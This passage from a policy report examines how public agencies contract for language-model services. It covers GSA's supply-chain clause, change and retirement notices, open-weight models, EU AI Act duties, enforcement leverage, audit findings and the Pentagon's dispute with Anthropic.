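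These objections are right that the integrator can't control what its upstream developer discloses, but they don't justify removing the integrator's duty. The integrator chose the model and can choose another, which the agency can't do once it has signed. A sensible contract would require the integrator to state before award which facts the developer won't provide.

Even when every company in the supply chain has to report problems, the news reaches the agency slowly. If the developer, the cloud company and the integrator each take seven days to pass on the news that a model has got worse, the agency waits 21 days. If the new release misfiles five more handwritten appeals a week than the old one, an extra 15 will be misfiled in that time. The integrator can keep the total to seven days by allowing the developer and the cloud company two days each and itself three.

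### Duties that follow the data

GSA tried different ways of reaching the other companies in the supply chain. The March draft made the contractor responsible for every "service provider", a term that covered any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the system. The June draft defined four roles and gave each its own companion clause. A developer trains the model or makes it available, an operator hosts it, an integrator configures it, and a service provider delivers the finished product. A company with two roles received two clauses. Letson and colleagues note that GSA asked industry whether it understood how to implement this arrangement.

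Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". A developer that posts a model for anyone to download may never learn that a benefits agency uses it. The developer never receives the agency's letters, so it can't leak them, and it has no contract with the integrator through which it could accept duties. Nvidia warned that the June draft would therefore have shut such developers out of government work. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, also called the flow-down duties for these developers unworkable (PSC 2026).

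GSA largely agreed. The final text drops the four role definitions and counts a company as a subcontractor only if it supplies something in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. The prime contractor must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the language model. It must use "best efforts" to vet them and can show compliance through flow-down terms, documented checks and signed attestations.

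The letter-sorting assistant could use the same model in three ways, and each would put different companies within the clause's reach.

| How the assistant runs the model | Who handles the letters | Does the clause reach the model's developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own online service | Integrator and developer | Probably |
| Through a cloud company that keeps the letters from the developer | Integrator and cloud company | No |
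| From a downloaded file on the integrator's own servers | Integrator | No |

Nvidia's principle works well for confidentiality, since only a company that handles the letters can misuse them, but not for information about design and changes, which the company that trained the model knows the most about. In the second arrangement, the cloud company could report a server fault but might know nothing about the training data. A privacy officer would probably prefer this arrangement because the developer never sees a claimant's letter, but it removes the developer's duty to explain a new release.

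An agency could deal with this by separating the two kinds of duty in its order. Data protection terms would bind whoever handles the letters. The integrator would have to get the model's developer to commit to providing design records and notices of change, or tell the agency in writing that the developer had refused.

### Open-weight models

Under the final clause, a prime contractor doesn't have to pass requirements about foreign origin and control down the supply chain for fully open models or open-source components, but it does for open-weight models. Few models qualify as fully open, because most of the best-known downloadable models, including Meta's Llama family, come without their full training data. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is probably one that does.

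The distinction probably matters most for companies that host models, because a publisher that never handles government data isn't a subcontractor under the new definition. If a cloud company ran a foreign open-weight model for the assistant, the integrator would have to pass the foreign-control terms on to that company. Few agencies could search trillions of words of public training data for signs of tampering, though GSA may have reasoned that outsiders can.

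More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter in July 2026 urging the government to protect open-weight models. They argued that anyone can inspect, modify and run such models, and that closed ones can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Many of the signatories profit from the spread of these models. Most buyers will also learn less from inspecting a model than the letter implies, because they can't tell from the parameters alone how it will treat, for example, a handwritten appeal.

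The stronger argument for the benefits agency is that it can keep the model file. Nobody upstream can switch that copy off or replace it with a retrained version under the same name, and the agency can check the file's hash at any time to confirm that it hasn't changed. But no developer has a duty to warn the agency, so if researchers find a serious flaw in the model, the agency has to learn about it from the news or an attentive integrator. It may get little help from government reviewers either. Will reports that White House officials said in August 2026 that the government would review only closed models for security risks, though they left room to change that.

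### When the developer withdraws a model

A weaker rule replaces the usual 30-day or 15-day overlap when another company controls the withdrawal. The contractor only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days of receiving it and, as Zava explains, make best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it is available. The rule sets no minimum period for testing.

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on 30 November and recommended a successor. If the assistant had used that version under a contract containing the clause, the integrator would have had five business days, until 7 October, to tell the agency. That would have left 54 days before the retirement, more than the ordinary rule provides. If a reseller between Anthropic and the integrator had also taken five business days, the agency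 would have heard by 15 October, allowing for a public holiday, with 46 days left.

The agency would have had that time because of Anthropic's practice of giving at least 60 days' notice, not because of the clause. If a developer gave only 14 days' notice and the integrator used its full five business days, the agency would have about a week left. If the successor came out on the day the old model stopped, the agency could not run the two side by side.

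An email to an account that nobody reads could arguably count as "receiving" notice, but an agency doesn't have to rely on being notified. Many developers post retirement dates publicly, and staff can check those pages every week once they know from the contract which models the assistant uses. Zava advises buyers to ask for the developer's notice along with the contractor's proposed migration dates. For a service that can't stop, the agency could also have the integrator keep a second model ready. An open-weight model would work well because nobody can withdraw the file, though the agency would have to test the fallback on its own letters in advance.

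### What EU law requires upstream

The EU's AI Act imposes information duties on developers directly, even on those that haven't agreed to them in a contract. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models, including large language models, must give documentation to companies that intend to build AI systems on those models. It must be enough for the companies to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. It must include, among other things, the model's permitted uses, its architecture, the technical requirements for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers must keep the documentation up to date, but these duties are subject to the protection of trade secrets.

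Like the incident-reporting duty in Article 55, these rules have applied since August 2025 and have been enforceable since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, so an integrator using an older model may still be waiting for the model's documents. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers promise to answer an integrator's reasonable request for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so neither made this promise.

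Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools, services or components to set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive. A small integrator could cite this duty when a larger company offers only standard terms. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so the duty won't apply before December 2027, and it probably won't cover an assistant that only sorts letters.

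The EU and GSA also treat open models differently. Unless its model poses systemic risk, a developer is exempt from Article 53's duty to document the model for integrators if it releases the weights under a free and open-source licence and publishes information on the model's architecture and use. It doesn't have to publish its training data, but it must publish a summary of the data's contents. An integrator that uses an exempt model may therefore have no right to ask the developer for information about it.

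The information owed under both articles goes to the company that builds the system, and a public buyer that only uses the finished assistant has no right to a copy. The buyer can use its own contract to require the integrator to deliver the developer's documentation and every update to it. A US agency could ask for the same documents. An American integrator that sells nothing in Europe has no legal claim to them, but a developer that also serves European customers has already had to write them.

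## Enforcement and bargaining power

A contract can require notice of every change, but when a supplier skips a notice, the agency loses the most obvious sign that one was due. The agency then has to discover the omission, show that the supplier breached the contract, and respond in a way that harms the supplier more than it harms claimants.

### Discovering that something is missing

The agency's own records provide the earliest warning of an unannounced change. If every answer carries a release identifier and the identifier changes on 3 March without notice, the agency knows when the switch happened and can ask about it. If the identifier stays the same but errors on the agency's 200 handwritten test appeals double within a month, something has probably changed, though staff should repeat the test before accusing the vendor.

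The agency then asks the supplier in writing which release has been running since 1 March and what has changed in it. An honest supplier may reply that an engineer forgot to send the notice. If the supplier denies any change and the agency later finds one in the supplier's logs, the agency has evidence of a false answer, which is more serious than a missed deadline.

Other evidence comes from outside the contract. Staff can read the upstream developer's release notes or call another agency that uses the same assistant. Employees of the supplier may also come forward. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company on the government's behalf for knowingly making false claims for federal money, and usually receives 15 to 30 per cent of any recovery. An engineer whose manager told her to delete faults from a report before the supplier sent its invoice might have such a case.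 The Act doesn't cover carelessness, and the falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that paying a claim despite knowing that the company broke a requirement is very strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that notices missing reports but pays every invoice without objecting may therefore weaken a later case.

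### From a withheld payment to termination

Refusing a new release does the least damage to the agency's relationship with the contractor, but the GSA clause doesn't include a right to refuse, so the agency has to write one into its order.

Withholding payment works if the contract ties payment to the delivery of information. A standard US defence clause has long let contracting officers withhold 10 per cent of the contract price when technical data arrives late or deficient. A civilian agency could get a similar effect by pricing the records for each release separately. If the supplier delivers the software without the test report, the agency pays only for the software. The price of the records has to be realistic, since US courts generally won't enforce a deduction meant to punish. An agency that has paid for a year's subscription in advance has no payment to withhold.

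Suing for damages is harder. Suppose the supplier reports a fault four weeks late and the assistant misfiles 20 extra appeals in that time. The agency would have to show that it would have acted on a prompt notice and that acting would have prevented those misfilings.

The GSA clause allows the agency to suspend use of the model at any time, and doing so stops the harm immediately. But staff then have to sort the letters by hand, which would occupy four or five people at 1,000 letters a day. The agency should state in its order whether it must keep paying during a suspension.

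If the supplier still doesn't comply, the agency can send a cure notice, which describes the failure and sets a deadline for correcting it. In US federal contracts, the deadline is usually at least ten days away. Crowell & Moring reported that GSA's June draft required written notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause. The agency should check whether its contract includes that step.

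Termination for cause ends a contract because the supplier broke it. Holland & Knight (2026) listed such termination among the June draft's main risks for contractors, along with suspension and liability for the cost of decommissioning (removing) the system. Will reports that GSA's final text capped that liability at 25 per cent of the affected task or delivery order. On a three-year order worth $1.2 million, the supplier would owe at most $300,000. If the agency had bought the same service through 12 quarterly orders of $100,000 and only one was affected, the cap would be $25,000. An agency that expects removal to be expensive therefore has a reason to place one large order.

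The cap is almost nothing for very cheap products. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their assistants to federal agencies for $1. If an agency accepted a similar offer under the new clause, the cap would be a quarter of its order, or 25 cents.

Termination for cause also carries a risk for the agency. If a court finds that the supplier wasn't in breach, it generally treats the decision as a termination for convenience, which the US government may order without fault by the supplier. The agency then has to pay for the work done and for certain costs of ending the contract. Many federal contracts run for one year with options for more, so an agency can instead decline the next option without proving a breach.

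Federal agencies also rate contractors' performance and consult the ratings when they award later contracts. A poor rating for failing to submit reports could worry a company that depends on government work, but it will matter much less to an upstream developer that has no federal contract to rate.

### What "efforts" clauses change

Suppose a contract says that the supplier "must provide" access to a successor model by 1 June. If the supplier misses that date, it is in breach, and the agency only has to prove that access wasn't provided on time. If the supplier must only use "reasonable efforts", the agency also has to show that the supplier didn't seriously try. Most of the evidence for that is in the supplier's emails and its correspondence with the upstream developer.

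The final GSA clause mixes both kinds of duty.

| Duty | Standard | What the agency would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Report a material change that degrades the system | Firm deadline: seven days from identification | When the supplier identified the change, and that it was material |
| Pass on an upstream developer's retirement notice | Firm deadline: five business days from receipt | When the notice arrived |
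| Give access to a successor while the old model runs | Reasonable efforts | That the supplier could have arranged access and didn't try properly |
| Make answers accurate and admit uncertainty | Reasonable efforts | Poor design or configuration, in addition to wrong answers |
| Provide tools for government tests | Best efforts | That the supplier left practical options untried |
| Vet subcontractors | Best efforts | That the checks were inadequate, in addition to a subcontractor's failure |

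"Best efforts" sounds stricter than "reasonable efforts", and English courts generally treat the similar phrase "best endeavours" as more demanding. American courts are divided, and many see little difference between "best" and "reasonable" efforts. Neither standard guarantees a result, as Zava notes about successor access.

Effort standards are justified because an integrator can't give access to a model that the upstream developer hasn't released, and a firm promise would make the integrator liable for the developer's delay. The agency can keep the standard but define what effort it requires. For example, the order could require the integrator to request access within two business days of learning about the successor, repeat the request weekly, tell the agency about every refusal, and keep copies of the correspondence. The agency could then use these records to check compliance, rather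 than argue about whether the integrator's effort was sincere.

Vague standards can also give officials too much power. Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Will that an administration with a political agenda could interpret the "reasonable efforts" duty on accuracy broadly, leaving some room for officials "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". He still thought the final text was better balanced than the drafts. Written steps would protect the supplier here too, because an official who disliked an answer would have to identify the step the supplier had missed.

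### When a threat to terminate is credible

Suppose the benefits agency is one year into its $1.2 million order, at $400,000 a year, when the supplier stops sending change notices and test results. This saves the supplier $2,500 a month, but the agency has to spend an extra $6,000 a month on staff who recheck letters and repair mistakes. The agency considers moving to a competitor that charges the same price and provides the information.

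| Cost of switching | Amount |
|---|---|
| Run a new competition | $60,000 |
| Connect and test the replacement | $90,000 |
| Sort letters by hand for 30 working days (1,000 hours at $40) | $40,000 |
| Total | $190,000 |

The table excludes the cost of removing the old system because the supplier must also repay that cost, provided it stays under the cap.

The agency would lose $46,000 by carrying out its threat to leave, because switching would cost $190,000 and save only 24 × $6,000, or $144,000. A supplier that knows this may ignore the threat, even with $800,000 of future payments at risk.

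Let *h* be the monthly cost of staying without the information, *n* the number of months left and *S* the cost of switching. The threat is credible when

*hn* > *S*.

In this case *S* / *h* is about 32, so the threat is credible only with at least 32 months left, and it gets weaker every month. If the supplier believed the threat, it would probably comply, because at a profit margin of 20 per cent it would otherwise lose about $6,700 of profit a month to save $2,500.

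The agency can make its threat credible by lowering *S* before a dispute begins. It can keep a second model connected and tested, own its test letters, and make sure it can order from another company that already has a place on a government-wide contract. If switching then costs $80,000, the threat is credible with 14 months left. Keeping the second model ready also costs money, so this approach suits services that would be expensive to lose.

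The agency should also count harm to people that falls outside its budget. A manager who looks only at the office's own spending would stay, but if claimants lose $5,000 a month through misfiled appeals, the monthly cost rises to $11,000, and leaving would avoid $264,000 in costs over two years.

A smaller penalty could work without any of this. If the contract makes $3,500 of each month's fee payable only when the records arrive, the supplier loses more by withholding them than it saves. The agency loses nothing by refusing to pay that amount, so the supplier has good reason to expect it to refuse.

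### What auditors and researchers found

Evidence from practice suggests that many public buyers have trouble much earlier, when they decide what to ask for. In June 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the Department of Defense had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, although many of its offices were already acquiring or using it. GAO examined the department's documents, interviewed officials and gathered information from 13 private companies about what they consider when they buy AI. The companies were a useful comparison, but GAO didn't measure whether better guidance leads to better contracts.

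GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined purchasing at the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and GSA, using documents and interviews. It found that the agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases and recommended that they start. If one office learns that a supplier sends its notices late, another may still sign with that supplier without knowing. These four agencies can't represent the whole government, but they include some of its largest technology buyers.

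Staff shortages make the problem worse. In December 2023, GAO reported that the Department of Defense hadn't formally defined its AI workforce, and so couldn't reliably say how many AI specialists it had or needed. A contracting officer may know how to send a cure notice but not be able to tell whether a test report shows a breach.

Cities have even fewer specialists. Nari Johnson, Elise Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed fewer than 20 employees of seven US cities. They found that cities often acquired AI without a conventional public purchase. A department might accept a free trial, buy a subscription too cheap to require competitive bids, or discover that a supplier had added AI to software the city already used. In each case the city may have accepted the supplier's standard terms before anyone could propose an information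 clause. Interviewees also described difficulties with AI vendors and with their own colleagues. The sample is too small to show how common these routes are, but the interviews explain how a city with good purchasing rules can still have AI systems that were never subject to them.

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 public-records requests to state and local agencies in 23 states about six kinds of predictive system, including tools used in courts, policing and child welfare. Most agencies disclosed little about how the systems worked or how developers had built and tested them. Some vendors claimed secrecy, but the professors also blamed agencies for failing to obtain or create the relevant records. Public-records requests can't always show whether an agency never received a document or chose not to release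 it, and the study predates current language models. Still, an agency that can't find a test report when someone requests it probably isn't using that report to supervise the supplier.

The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José set up in 2023, tries to give local buyers more bargaining power by having them ask vendors the same questions. Its members share templates, including an AI fact sheet that vendors complete. The sheet covers topics such as training data, performance measures, the conditions in which a system works poorly, and how the vendor updates it. A vendor may ignore a 12-page questionnaire written by one small town, but if it expects hundreds of public bodies to send the same short form, it has a reason to prepare one good set of answers. San José also publishes a register of AI systems it uses, so other buyers can see some of what it learned.

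From experience with the sheet, we know more about whether vendors can answer than about whether their answers are right. Vendors describe their own products, and no published study appears to have compared completed sheets with independent tests. A sheet from the time of purchase also goes out of date with the next release unless the contract requires a new one. The sheet is still a good start for a buyer with no AI specialists, because the buyer learns something before signing even if the vendor leaves the "test data" box empty.

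### The burden on small suppliers

Industry groups argue that heavy duties will drive firms away from government work. PSC asked GSA for a phased timetable and warned that compliance burdens could fall disproportionately on some firms. That concern is reasonable, because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller contract. If notices, records and tests cost $30,000 a year, they equal 7.5 per cent of a $400,000 annual contract but 75 per cent of a $40,000 one. A large supplier can also reuse part of the work for 50 customers, while a new company may have only one.

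If small firms leave, the buyer also loses bargaining power. The benefits agency can threaten to switch if it has five possible replacements, but with only one it has little choice except to accept late reports. An overly demanding clause could therefore produce less information.

The prediction remains largely untested, since the final clause had been mandatory for less than two months by early December 2026. It comes mainly from companies and associations that would save money under lighter rules. GAO found in 2021 that the number of small businesses with defence contracts had fallen by 43 per cent between 2011 and 2020, although the department's spending with small businesses had risen. Many causes could explain that fall, and the figures don't isolate the effect of paperwork.

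Buyers can reduce the burden on suppliers without giving up the information. They could accept a standard fact sheet, pay separately for records, and require monthly test reports only for systems whose mistakes seriously hurt people. An agency needs little more than a notice when the model changes for an assistant that suggests meeting times, but it needs the test reports for a system that sorts benefit appeals. If a supplier can't afford to provide those reports at the offered price, the agency should pay more or choose another product.

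### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The largest public fight over the terms of an AI contract in 2026 concerned permitted uses. Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, the company had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January 2026 that its AI contracts should permit "any lawful use".

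On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, a period that ended on 2 September. The restrictions also apply to defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

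The Pentagon maintained that it needed to use the models for all lawful purposes. This argument has some merit because a military can't easily plan around a tool whose supplier may forbid a lawful mission, and voters can't remove a company's executives. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Amodei argued in February that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A limit to lawful purposes is also weak where legislators haven't yet written rules for what AI makes possible.

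Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk that the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

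On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The designation stands until a court rules otherwise. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had apparently not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but three cases are a limited basis for a prediction.

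The dispute shows how difficult switching can be even for a very strong buyer. The Pentagon had similar contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, yet it allowed up to 180 days to remove one company's products, six times the GSA clause's evaluation period for a major new version. The dispute also shows that a supplier may refuse a term even when a large contract is at stake. A benefits agency negotiating with the same developer through a small integrator would have far less to offer or threaten, and no comparable power to keep a company out of other firms' government work.

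Suppliers can also gain leverage by objecting together. GSA's March draft, published on the day of the removal order, would have let the government use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring report that GSA had withdrawn this broad licence by June, after industry objected.

The case is weak evidence about whether developers would accept information clauses, because the two sides could have agreed on every test report and change notice and still disagreed about autonomous weapons. A company might also accept every lawful use of its system but keep its error rates secret.

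Information matters more to the legal power that the Pentagon used. The 2018 Act defines supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product or manipulate how it works. A buyer that holds a fixed copy of a model, checks its hash and tests each release can gather evidence about whether a supplier has secretly altered it. Such checks wouldn't prove that a supplier will never do so, but they would give officials and judges more to examine than each side's account of the other's motives.

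The ruling could also affect what suppliers are willing to write down. Anthropic says the ruling leaves US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A developer that shares this fear might hesitate to state in a design record that its model is too unreliable for a use the military wants. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but a defence buyer could guard against it by promising in the contract not to treat an honest statement of a system's limits as a refusal to perform.
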